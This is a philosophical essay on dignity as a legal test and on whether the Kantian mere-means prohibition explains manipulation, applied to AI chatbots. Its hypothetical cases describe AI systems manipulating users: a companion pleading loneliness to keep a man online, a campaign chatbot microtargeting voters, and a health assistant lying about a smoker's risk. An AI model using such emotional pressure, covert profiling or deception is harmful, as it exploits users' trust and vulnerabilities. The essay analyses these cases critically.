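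Sometimes the disagreement is within a single court. On 14 September 1989 the Constitutional Court ruled on whether prosecutors could use the diary of a man accused of a sexual murder, in which he had written about his dangerous inclinations long before the crime. Four judges found that this would violate his dignity. The other four thought the public interest in effective and fair prosecution could justify it. Because there was no majority for a violation, the diary stayed in evidence. All eight judges were experts considering the same facts and precedents. One case doesn't show how often experts disagree, but a test that very often splits them like this is clearly not determinate.

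Consent matters just as much to a companion chatbot. Suppose the man in the farewell case has chosen a setting called "clingy", knows what it does, and likes it when the companion begs him to stay. By the peep-show judges' reasoning, his choice might not count, and the developer would have to remove the setting. By the 2020 judges' reasoning, removing it would override his dignity, provided that he chose freely, since they required a decision to die to be free of undue influence and pressure. But we were hoping the object formula would help us define undue influence, so the more modern conception of dignity is circular in the same way as Kleingeld's genuine consent.

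### Canada tries dignity as a legal test

Most of the courts discussed here used dignity alongside other rules, so it is hard to tell how much it affected their decisions. Its effect is easier to assess in Canada, where the Supreme Court in *Law* (1999) made injury to dignity part of the test for discrimination under the constitution's equality clause.

The case was about Nancy Law, a thirty-year-old widow whom the government refused a survivor's pension because of her age. The judges decided that she had to show both that the law treated her worse than older widows and that it demeaned her dignity. To make dignity easier to assess, they listed four contextual factors: whether the claimant's group was already disadvantaged, how well the law fitted the group's actual needs and circumstances, whether the law was meant to help people who were worse off, and how important the interest at stake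 was. Law lost because the judges thought younger widows could more easily provide for themselves in the long run.

The judges also tried to settle whose standpoint to take. An Ontario court summed up their approach in 2003, saying that a judge should take the view of a reasonable person who is dispassionate and fully informed, but who shares the claimant's attributes and circumstances. This is probably as good a compromise as anyone will find. McCrudden sympathises with it but thinks that in practice judges sometimes imposed their own views.

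His example is *Gosselin* (2002). Quebec paid people under thirty a welfare benefit below the poverty line unless they took part in work or training programmes. The majority found no discrimination, and the chief justice reasoned that the scheme promoted young people's dignity by encouraging them to become self-sufficient. Four of the nine judges dissented, and a reasonable, well-informed 25-year-old with no money for rent could easily have sided with them.

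In *Kapp* (2008) the Court gave up the test. Commercial fishers, most of them not Aboriginal, had protested against a licence that gave three Aboriginal bands exclusive salmon fishing for 24 hours, which they called racial discrimination. The judges rejected their claim because the licence was part of a programme to help a disadvantaged group. They also admitted that dignity had caused difficulties "as a legal test". In a passage McCrudden quotes, they called it "an abstract and subjective notion" that could be confusing and hard to apply even with the four factors. It had also become an extra burden on people who claimed discrimination, though the Court had meant it to enrich the idea of equality.

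The second reason is that a vague condition puts whoever has to prove it at a disadvantage, because every doubt counts against them. If a scoring sheet let a chatbot's reply pass unless raters could agree that it violated the user's dignity, then the less clear the word "dignity" was, the more replies would pass.

The Court still described dignity as an essential value behind the equality guarantee, but it stopped requiring claimants to prove an injury to their dignity. It now uses dignity to explain the law, without making it a test for individual claims. A developer could likewise cite dignity in a specification as the reason for its rules on persuasion and leave it out of the evaluation.

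Narrower wording didn't end the difficulties, however. After *Kapp* the judges asked whether a law perpetuated prejudice or stereotypes, and by 2013 they had to explain that claimants didn't necessarily have to prove those either. Some of the trouble evidently came from the subject rather than the word "dignity", since it is hard to decide which unequal treatment is unfair whatever words the test uses.

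### Is dignity vaguer than other standards?

Carozza defends dignity by pointing out that equality, reasonableness, proportionality and what is necessary in "a democratic society" are also vague and open to manipulation, yet nobody proposes to abolish them. *Dictatorship of the obscure*, an essay on the interpretation of human rights, adds that such norms become less open over time, because earlier decisions and legal doctrine constrain how judges can read them. The German rules on hidden microphones are a good example of this narrowing.

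Carozza also argues that disagreement between countries needn't be a fault. Lawyers in the natural law tradition have long held that a general principle can have several legitimate applications, and that each community has to settle on one. Germany may then ban laser games and Britain allow them without either misunderstanding dignity. He thinks McCrudden found examples of open conflict by looking where it was most likely, since it would be astonishing if courts agreed about abortion, euthanasia and hate speech. He says the incoherence is much less apparent on the death penalty.

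McCrudden concedes much of this. He admits that most of his material comes from national courts interpreting different texts, and that Germany's absolute guarantee of dignity or Israel's alligator case may be outliers. He also accepts that his standard for consensus may be too high.

I think the defence succeeds against the claim that dignity is useless to courts. It helps less when someone needs a determinate test, because it depends on institutions that gradually clarify the word by deciding cases. German judges have been interpreting their dignity clause for more than seventy years, while a company that writes "respect human dignity" into a chatbot's instructions has no decided cases about chatbots to draw on. Carozza's point about legitimate variety also doesn't help much within a single country, or when two raters score the same transcript. The comparison with other vague standards isn't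 entirely favourable either, since the Canadian judges tried both equality and dignity as tests and kept only equality.

Dignity can also be defended by giving it a narrower meaning. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tied it to humiliation, which he understood as treatment that gives someone a sound reason to feel that his self-respect has suffered. Raters could probably apply this fairly consistently to a chatbot that mocks its users. This narrower meaning also explains the forced stripping better than "mere means" does. But it would leave out several of the German court's leading cases, because humiliation is not the main threat to passengers on a hijacked aircraft, and someone who never learns of a wiretap has no occasion to feel humiliated. Tiedemann argues that humiliation is unsuitable as the basis of the legal concept.

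This account is hard to apply to persuasion because successful manipulation often feels pleasant or doesn't feel like anything. The man in the farewell case may go to bed flattered. Margalit's definition requires a sound reason to feel injured, not the feeling itself, so we could say that the man has such a reason whether or not he notices it. But to show that the reason is sound, we would have to explain what was wrong with the companion's plea, and calling it humiliating doesn't explain that.

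On Engi's own narrower account, someone violates another person's dignity if he both treats her as a being to whom he owes no justification and disregards her vulnerability as a human being. The first condition looks promising, since the party in the campaign case would find it awkward to explain to the anxious voter, to her face, why she was reading about burglary. Engi adds the second because most wrongs are hard to justify and few of them violate dignity. But the second condition fits manipulators less well, since they tend to pay close attention to other people's vulnerabilities. A companion that tells a lonely man that it is lonely relies on his vulnerability to persuade him. Engi could reply that recognising someone's vulnerability means respecting it as well as noticing it. That is a natural reading, but we then have to decide which appeals to a lonely man's feelings are respectful.

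Of the three complaints, McCrudden's holds up best. The formula has enough content to condemn torture, and dignity covers insults that respect for choices might miss, but neither point settles whether the user's consent should count. A developer has an advantage here because, unlike a judge bound by a constitution, it can write its own rule. The rule could say, for example, that an adult may ask an assistant for nagging, guilt and scare stories but not for false statements about his health, and that he can withdraw the request at any time. Two raters who disagree about Wackenheim could apply that rule to the smoker and get the same answer. But the answer would come from the developer's decision about consent, and a developer who agreed with the peep-show judges could write the opposite rule and appeal to dignity just as confidently.

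## Does the mere-means prohibition explain what is wrong with manipulation?

A rule that lets an adult ask for nagging, guilt and scare stories assumes that an assistant needs permission to use these but not to give true reasons. Theories of manipulation offer explanations of that difference, mostly without relying on Kant. If the mere-means prohibition explains what is wrong with manipulation, it should condemn roughly the same replies that the best of these theories classify as manipulative. But it also condemns conduct that hardly anyone would call manipulative, and it does not easily condemn the health assistant's lie to the smoker, which all the main theories count as manipulation.

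### What makes influence manipulative?

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

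One suggestion is that manipulation is hidden influence, which its target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily discover. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it this way in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), where they worry about companies that know people's weaknesses and when they are easiest to sway. The party's chatbot in the campaign case fits this definition. But Tonya can hardly fail to notice that Irving is nagging her, and the man in the farewell case can see that the companion wants him to stay. He may not know that his staying earns the company money, so perhaps the motive is hidden even if the influence isn't. That reply doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone in the house knows the motive.

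Noggle explains manipulation as tricking people into faulty attitudes. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he described manipulators as pulling psychological levers to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This explains why frightening smokers isn't always manipulative. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may produce a fear that roughly matches the danger, while the health assistant deliberately produces more fear than the danger warrants.

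Somebody has to decide which fears are out of proportion. On one version of the theory, Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to give her an attitude he considers faulty; on another, the attitude must actually be faulty. Raters can check facts more easily than motives, but under the second version they may suspect manipulation wherever people make choices the raters would not. Sarah Skwire made this complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who she thought showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A rater who lives on a safe street could easily treat the anxious voter with her burglary figures the same way.

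Trickery also doesn't obviously cover pressure, as when a doctor lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, therefore proposes that all forms of manipulation involve mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that manipulative pressure works when the target gives in against his own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. This account handles the farewell case well. If the man thinks the chatbot is lonely, he probably has a false belief. If he knows it isn't, but stays because of the plea while thinking he ought to be asleep, he acts akratically. But people sometimes give in to pressure sensibly. Tonya might decide that a week of Irving's sulking would be worse than changing her plans, and it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

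Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On his view manipulators are negligent, because they choose a method for its effect and don't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. He compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk without concern for the truth. A manipulator, unlike a liar, need not want you to believe something false, so manipulation can leave you with a true belief. Klenk imagines an *Othello* in which Desdemona has been unfaithful. Iago's scheming leads Othello to the truth, but Othello could still complain about how he got there. The anxious voter could make the same complaint even though her burglary figures were accurate.

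The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a definition closer to the language of dignity. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He doesn't think this covers every case, and in his book *Manipulation*, from the same year, he doubts that any single definition could. He also argues there that a manipulative act may be good, for instance when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health.

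In the table, "yes" means that the reply is manipulative. The vaccination assistant's deployer again wants only to inform people.

| Mark of manipulation | Vaccination | Farewell | Campaign | Smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The influence is hidden | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| It induces a mistake | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The influencer doesn't care about giving reasons | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
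| It doesn't respect reflective choice | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The answer about the smoker is the same on every account of manipulation, whereas the accounts of "merely as a means" differed more about him than about anyone else. For the campaign, the pattern is closer to the reverse. On Kleingeld's account, the campaign was wrong simply because the voter's consent played no part in the party's plans, but on Noggle's, the answer depends on whether the burglary figures distorted the voter's fears or her attention.

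### Does microtargeting use voters merely as means?

Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland think the mere-means prohibition explains what is wrong with manipulation. Their chapter *Microtargeting people as a mere means*, in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), is about political microtargeting, in which a party uses personal data to send each voter a tailored message. They argue that the party uses voters merely as means because it doesn't care enough about their consent.

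Most critics of microtargeting worry about its effects on voters and elections. Jongepier and Wieland point out that nobody knows how much it contributed to the Brexit vote or to Donald Trump's election. If it turned out to have had no bad effects, critics who looked only at effects would have no objection left. Jongepier and Wieland want to be able to criticise a party for how it treats people even when its advertisements fail. One of their colleagues similarly found personalised shoe adverts bothersome because of the sellers' indifference, rather than the risk of buying unwanted shoes.

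There is some evidence that the technique can work. In two experiments, Zarouali and colleagues (2020) used software to classify people as introverts or extraverts from their writing, then showed them invented political adverts. In the first, Dutch participants saw an advert for a left-wing green party. A version full of confident assertions and commands improved extraverts' opinion of the party more than a mismatched version did. In the second, which advertised a right-wing liberal party, introverts responded more strongly to a warning that the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to the message that the country was safer than ever.

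The experiments measured people's reactions to adverts, not their votes, and the researchers warned that writing is an uncertain guide to personality. The results also don't show that the matched adverts misled anyone, since people might prefer a party that talks the way they do.

Jongepier and Wieland must first show that the party uses voters at all. They think it does if it knowingly gives voters a role in its plans. The party can't avoid this charge by hiring an advertiser and deliberately not finding out how the extra votes came in, because it is to blame for that ignorance.

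They then adopt Kleingeld's idea of consent as a limiting condition, and replace the genocidal dictator in her example with a company called Oxbridge Analytica, which profiles people's moral principles to help elect a fascist. One user, Frank, sincerely agrees, but the company would have gone ahead without his agreement, so it uses him merely as a means, as it does everyone else.

Jongepier and Wieland, however, think that caring about consent takes more than reasoning in the right way. If Oxbridge Analytica resolved to proceed only with permission, but forgot to ask or hired nobody to make sure that it had permission, it wouldn't care adequately. They also think a company can care adequately partly for the sake of its reputation, provided that it has moral reasons too.

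They list eleven ways of failing to care about a person's consent:

- not paying attention to her or even noticing her
- ignoring what she says
- keeping her in the dark
- not checking that she has understood
- not asking her permission
- making it harder for her to protest
- pressuring her, so that she can't easily see how to avoid being used
- forcing her to consent
- silencing her protest or making her seem less credible
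- tricking her into consenting
- tricking her into being used

Not every item applies in every situation. Kerstein's lost hikers needn't ask the man they follow, because he would very probably agree, but two men following a woman should ask. Surprise parties are also acceptable. Jongepier and Wieland think companies can seldom presume agreement online, and that their habit of doing so is part of the problem.

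It also matters what the voter is supposed to consent to. Jongepier and Wieland consider whether the party should ask permission for the microtargeting itself. They decide that it would be odd to ask people whether they want to be manipulated, and that a warning would probably spoil the effect anyway. They think the party has to care about the voter's answer to the question "can we have your vote?" The party does ask that question, but on their view it then tricks people into giving their votes.

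The trick is easy to see in the second experiment, because a country can't be both in danger and safer than ever. But the researchers wrote those adverts for a study, and a real party could avoid contradicting itself. Jongepier and Wieland therefore describe a subtler trick, which they call the chameleon effect, using an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2018). A politician promises Alice, who dislikes immigrants, to cut immigration, and promises progressive Bob to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market. The politician tells unemployed people that monthly benefits will rise, and tells people who want lower taxes that nobody will receive benefits for more than a year. The politician could keep all four promises. But each voter sees a different single-issue party, and may be badly wrong about which policies it would put first or drop in coalition talks.

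This is a plausible account of what is wrong in the campaign case, where every statement is true. But how far the campaign tricks voters depends on what they expect. Someone who gets a leaflet about the local hospital doesn't conclude that the party cares only about hospitals, and she can ask her neighbour what his leaflet was about. The anxious voter doesn't know that the chatbot chose the topic of burglary for her, so she has less reason to discount the emphasis. Suppose the chatbot told her that it picks topics to suit each person, and the party published everything it tells other people. The charge of trickery would then be much weaker, even if the party were as indifferent to her as before.

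### Is the argument circular?

Kleingeld's requirement of genuine consent is circular as a test for manipulation, because consent that results from manipulation isn't genuine. Jongepier and Wieland treat microtargeting as a form of manipulation and want to explain what is wrong with it, so their argument faces the same problem, as they recognize.

They answer that the party's failure to care is what matters morally. The eleven items describe what that failure consists of. We can therefore show that a party doesn't care, and conclude that it merely uses its voters, without first deciding whether its adverts are manipulative.

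This works for much of the list. An auditor needs no theory of manipulation to find out whether a deployer informed its users, asked them and let them refuse. But it doesn't work for the item that Jongepier and Wieland mainly rely on, tricking a person into giving her vote. On Noggle's theory such trickery is manipulation, and they cite Noggle to explain what tricking is. Without that item their case is weak, because they accept that the party asks for votes and doesn't obviously force anyone or hide the other parties, though they think frightening adverts may exert some pressure. So they infer the lack of care from the trickery, when they had promised to use the lack of care to explain what is wrong with the trickery.

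They could reply that misleading someone is a plainer idea than manipulating her. We can often establish that an advert misled a voter about a party's priorities without settling what manipulation is. This breaks the circle, but then the advert is wrong because it breaks the rule "don't mislead voters about your priorities", and the mere-means prohibition is no longer what condemns it.

Their description of adequate care raises a similar difficulty. They contrast a party that cares about consent only because it wants votes with one that treats voters as citizens who can make up their own minds. The second party, they say, would tell people about its positions, achievements and priorities, and wouldn't send conflicting messages. That is close to a definition of rational persuasion. If caring about consent means persuading people rationally, then manipulators fail to care about consent by definition.

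Jongepier and Wieland would have had a better answer if they had changed what the voter is asked to consent to. It is odd to ask people whether they want to be manipulated, but a party could sensibly ask, "May we guess your personality from your typing and choose our topics accordingly?" That question describes the method without condemning it, and plenty of people might say yes. A party that never asks this question leaves voters uninformed and acts without their permission. Both failures are on the list, and neither depends on trickery, so the argument would condemn the campaign chatbot without being circular. If the method stopped working once voters knew about it, as they expect, that would be a reason to tell voters.

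Asking for consent doesn't make everything acceptable. In an example Jongepier and Wieland credit to the philosopher Susan Brison, someone at a meeting asks the first woman who comes in whether she consents to making the coffee. The question wrongs her even if the person asking would happily accept a no. Secretly profiling voters may wrong them in the same direct way, in which case talk of consent only distracts from the wrong. Jongepier and Wieland say they don't fully agree with each other about how to respond. They think a party could in principle microtarget people while caring about their consent, but that this is so unlikely in practice that a ban doesn't seem excessive to them.

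### Manipulating people for their own good

The smoker would find it hard to complain that the assistant used him, since it acted only for the sake of his health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. It is plausible both that he does right on balance and that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Harm doesn't explain why, because his trick protects her. Loss of autonomy doesn't easily explain it either, because he helps her carry out her own free decision, though perhaps he takes control away from her for a moment.

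The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 paper the encyclopedia reports, thinks the mere-means prohibition can explain what is wrong with manipulation. He argues that manipulators use a person's reason for their own ends rather than bypassing it. The smoker considers his risk and decides to quit, much as he might have done with true figures, and the assistant planned on that reasoning. Renzo replies to the objection that the smoker is serving his own ends by arguing that the manipulator still imposes an end on him, that of reaching his goal, and doesn't treat him as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

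On Renzo's view, the assistant uses the smoker's fear and judgement as tools, which explains better than Kleingeld's view how a man can be a means to his own recovery. But an honest doctor who tells the smoker his real risk also relies on the smoker's judgement to make him quit. The assistant differs from the doctor because it gives the smoker false information, not because it uses his judgement. Renzo's point about freedom is also sound, but it seems to belong to the other half of Kant's formula, which requires us to respect people as ends.

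Jongepier and Wieland deal with such cases by dropping the requirement that the agent pursue his own ends. In their example, someone gets your money through a false promise, invests it, and gives everything to a charity you love. They think he still uses you merely as a means. Their view makes it easy to condemn the health assistant, which never asked the smoker whether it could exaggerate.

But the example may be convincing partly because it involves money, since the borrower takes something that belongs to you and the assistant takes nothing from the smoker. And if the agent's ends don't matter, "using" a person means little more than knowingly doing something to him for a purpose. The passer-by who gives the unconscious jogger CPR would then be using her. Jongepier and Wieland can excuse him, because she would surely agree to it. But the prohibition then becomes a ban on treating people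 in ways they haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to, and the word "means" adds nothing to it.

On Noggle's theory, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This easily covers the smoker, who now believes something false about his own health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the theory because people often experience manipulation as a violation, unlike an ordinary mistake. If the smoker had reached the same false figure by misreading a table, he would have nobody to resent. The mere-means prohibition helps to explain some of the resentment people feel at being manipulated. The man in the farewell case can say that a company led him into a mistake and profited from it. The smoker may still resent that someone chose his mistake for him, but he can't say that anyone made money from him.

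Sunstein gives a further, non-Kantian reason against manipulating people for their own good. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he points out that manipulators replace people's own choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives. The health assistant may not know that the smoker has panic attacks, or that he used to drink when he was frightened. This is a good argument against a policy of lying to smokers, but it doesn't show that a particular lie is wrong if it benefits the person deceived. Anyone who thinks the assistant wronged this smoker therefore needs another reason.

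### Open threats and honest indifference

The mere-means prohibition also condemns conduct that isn't manipulative. A mugger uses his victim merely as a means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but he doesn't manipulate her. Sunstein notes that coercion typically depends on transparency, because people have to understand a threat before they can give in to it. If a companion app threatens to delete two years of a user's conversations unless he buys a subscription tonight, he knows what the company wants and how it plans to get it.

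A rater who asked only whether the company merely used this man would probably say yes, as she would for the farewell reply and the campaign chatbot. She would then give the same score to problems that need different remedies. Telling voters about the profiling might fix the problem with the campaign, but disclosure would not fix the threat, because the company has already told the man everything about it.

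In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein says that on Kantian grounds manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, since they all insult people's dignity and deprive them of agency. He may well be right, but a reason that applies to all three can't help a developer tell manipulation from the other two.

Honest advertising raises a different problem. Suppose a shop puts up a billboard with a picture of a shoe and its true price, and doesn't care whether passers-by mind looking at it. Jongepier and Wieland say that billboards can be intrusive, because people can hardly avoid seeing them, but needn't trick anyone. They also think that everyone who uses people, shops included, should care about those people's consent. The shop uses the attention of passers-by without noticing them as individuals or asking them anything, so it probably fails the consent test, unless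 we presume that most people would agree to look. Yet it hasn't tricked anyone, and on Noggle's theory it hasn't manipulated them.

On Klenk's theory, a shop might manipulate people by telling them what a shoe costs. If it shows the price only because doing so sells shoes, and not because a price gives people a reason to buy or not to buy, it has chosen its method carelessly in his sense. Klenk could accept this, since he allows that manipulation can produce true beliefs. But the same reasoning would condemn a vaccination assistant whose deployer had it give true reasons merely because they increased uptake. Klenk's theory is the closest of the four to the mere-means prohibition because both depend on the influencer's attitude, which also makes his theory the hardest to apply to a transcript.

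Some philosophers doubt that a single wrong underlies all these cases. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't wrong as such, because no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Cohen's idea of manipulation is very broad, and includes gently calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes better. Sophie Gibert, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

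If Gibert is right, a developer should find out which rights users have and write rules to protect them. The smoker's right is easy to name, because people are entitled to the truth from whoever advises them about their health. The anxious voter's right is harder to name. It would be something like a right against anyone secretly guessing at her personality to choose what political information she sees, and we would need reasons to believe in it besides our dislike of the campaign chatbot. The mere-means prohibition may provide some of those reasons, because the party studied her only to find out what would move her and never asked whether she minded. If so, the prohibition would justify a rule against secret profiling, and raters would apply only the rule.

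## Who treats the user as a means when the persuader is a machine?

In the campaign case, the party decided to profile voters, but the chatbot chose the burglary figures for the anxious voter, and perhaps nobody at the party knows that she saw them. In the farewell case, no person may have written the sentence about being lonely. Many companion apps do answer goodbyes with emotional pressure, according to research described in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

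So far the deployer has counted as the agent in all four cases. That assumption needs a defence, because the most careful accounts of using someone merely as a means depend on the agent's reasoning. Kleingeld, for example, asks whether the agent treated the other person's consent as a limiting condition. If a chatbot does no reasoning of that kind, and its owners never thought about this particular man, it is hard to know whose reasoning to examine.

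### Can a chatbot have a maxim?

A chatbot would need aims of its own to have a maxim, or principle of action. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have such aims. On Keshet's account, they turn inputs into probable outputs, and their words are about things only in a derived sense. The outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons", and Keshet argues that picking at random among likely words isn't choosing.

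In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the companion didn't even lie when it said it was lonely. The man still understood the sentence, so a rule against false statements would have to cover what users will take the words to mean.

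Other philosophers are more open to attributing mental states to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of what it takes to represent the world. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) relies on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The paper argues that such attributions do explain the behaviour of language models when they use a new name to refer to something. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as human, finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them.

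Kleingeld's account wouldn't be usable here even on the generous view. Suppose the companion does intend to keep the man talking. On her account, it then uses him merely as a means unless it restricts its use of him as a matter of moral principle. A system with intentions but no moral principles would therefore fail her test whenever it used anyone, even if it always accepted a refusal. Since every such system that uses people would fail, the test couldn't help someone tell good ones from bad.

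### The company behind the chatbot

The simplest answer is that the company uses the man, and the chatbot is its tool. This is obviously right if an employee told the chatbot to plead with people who say goodnight. But the company may only have trained it to keep conversations going. Training would then have made pleas more frequent if they worked, and the company could say it didn't know about them.

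Jongepier and Wieland have a reply to this, since they don't excuse a party that avoids finding out how its advertiser wins votes. But a company is to blame for its ignorance only if it could have known better. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies usually could, and compare these companies with novelists and video game developers. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, reports of suicides among young men increased, but he could do little about the copies already sold. Game developers can watch what players do and change the game. AI companies control the content less, because each user steers the conversation, but they can monitor conversations closely and update the system. When the makers of the companion app Replika noticed that it was sexually harassing users, they reduced its capacity for erotic role-play.

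Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, similarly proposes that we could attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designer's aims, the product itself, its user's aims or its foreseeable effects, much as negligence law holds people responsible for harm they should have foreseen.

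However, negligence isn't the same as using someone. A company whose assistant carelessly misstates a drug dose may be badly at fault, but it gains nothing from the mistake. Culpable ignorance seems to count as using someone only if the company benefits from what it avoided learning about. The companion's maker earns money from the extra forty minutes, and it could easily have asked why people who had said goodnight were still typing.

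This answer handles the farewell case well, but it depends on somebody gaining. Suppose instead that a hobbyist trains a companion on old novels and love letters, gives it away and keeps no records. The companion makes the same plea because lovers in novels plead when they part. This is technically plausible. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, name imitation of human text as the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative without anyone intending it. The man again loses forty minutes of sleep. The hobbyist may have been careless, but he hasn't used the man for anything. Anyone who thinks the two pleas are equally manipulative needs an explanation that doesn't depend on a company's motives.

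### Behaving as a manipulator would

In *Manipulative machines*, another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and two co-authors start from the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that manipulation, like most crimes, requires a guilty mind. For Baron, a manipulator intends to get somebody to do something and cares too little about that person as an agent. Pepp and her co-authors try to define manipulation by the influence alone, without requiring a guilty mind.

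Influence alone isn't enough for manipulation, as they show with the example of Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, gets scared and changes her step. The mud has caused a false belief and a groundless fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. So they add the condition that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The mud doesn't meet this condition, because it looks like a crack for reasons unrelated to its effect on people. If the companion pleads because pleas kept earlier users online, it meets the condition whether or not it intends anything.

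They think we should probably use the word "manipulation" this way, and are less interested in whether it already has this meaning. Lawmakers can't do much about chance events like the mud, but they can act against systems that repeat a harmful influence because it works. Rules against such systems also wouldn't require judges to guess at anyone's state of mind. They also discuss a more cautious option, which is to call machines manipulative only loosely, as we say that a thermometer "tells" us the temperature.

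The hobbyist's companion shows a weakness in their condition. Novelists gave their characters pleas partly because pleas work on people, so that tendency helps explain the chatbot's sentence, but only indirectly, through several steps. The condition doesn't specify how direct the explanation has to be.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google, avoid this problem in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) by ignoring where a reply came from. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. By that definition, the plea is equally manipulative in both companions, and a rater can judge it without training records. The disadvantage is that a one-off reply counts as much as one the companion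 gives regularly.

For roughly that reason, Carroll and colleagues think a definition that leaves out intent is too broad. They analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They use "intent" to mean only that we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they explicitly don't excuse designers. In the farewell case, the incentive is clear if longer conversations earned the companion more reward in training. The harm is small and debatable, because the man may have enjoyed himself.

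Covertness is harder to apply. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The man can see that the companion is pressing him to stay, but its plea is neither a threat nor a good argument. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses some of the same concepts, treats guilt trips as a classic case where covertness is a poor guide to manipulation. If the company's hidden financial interest is enough to make the plea covert, we have to decide which other facts a user must know, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they have no general answer.

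If behaviour is enough to make a system manipulative, we can condemn the plea without finding anyone who intended it. But then the plea doesn't necessarily treat the man as a means, because a means serves somebody's ends and this approach doesn't require anyone to have ends. Dürig's word "object" might still apply, but the object formula would then depend entirely on that word, which is vaguer than "means".

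### Imitating someone who has reasons

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how we should evaluate influence that arises from an interaction without an identifiable human intention behind it. The interaction itself may be wrong. When people argue with each other, each treats the other as someone who can ask for reasons and owes reasons in return. A chatbot imitates this exchange but cannot owe anyone anything. According to one argument, dignity requires us to respect ourselves as well as others, so someone who treats a mere thing as his equal debases himself, and a company that lures him into doing so offends his dignity. Monti and colleagues (2026), writing about Replika, similarly argue that a chatbot risks dehumanising people if it invites them to engage emotionally when by its nature it cannot reciprocate.

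This view does explain something peculiar about the farewell case. If it is right, the man gave up sleep out of consideration for something that nobody can disappoint. The view applies equally to the hobbyist's companion.

But this argument would rule out even the clearest case of legitimate persuasion, the vaccination assistant, which also imitates a conversation between equals when it gives its reasons and accepts a refusal. Voinea and colleagues take a more sympathetic view of users. They think users are playing a game of make-believe, as readers of novels do, and quote several who say they know their companion isn't real. People who cry over a character in a novel don't debase themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because companies make the fiction "leaky". Their chatbots remember earlier conversations and simulate sympathy, and the messages appear in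 an interface much like the one people use with their friends.

A narrower version of the argument is more promising. Some reasons depend on who gives them. "I'll be lonely" is a reason to stay only if somebody will actually be lonely, whereas the risk of flu is a reason to get vaccinated whether the woman hears about it from a doctor, a leaflet or a chatbot. A developer could forbid a chatbot from offering its own feelings or needs as reasons for the user to do something. This rule doesn't depend on the concept of dignity, and raters could apply it to a transcript, where it would separate the vaccination reply from the farewell reply. It would not help the smoker or the anxious voter, whose chatbots never mention themselves, and it would need revising if AI systems turned out to have feelings.

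### What could stand in for a maxim?

We still need evidence of somebody's aims to apply the mere-means prohibition itself. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) shows how a program could compute whether an action is permissible, using a causal model of the action and two readings of "treated as a means". Supplying the agent's goals, which the model needs as an input, is harder than the calculation, because nobody has a reliable list of goals for a trained chatbot. An auditor could look instead at the training objective, the deployer's instructions and what the system does when a user refuses.

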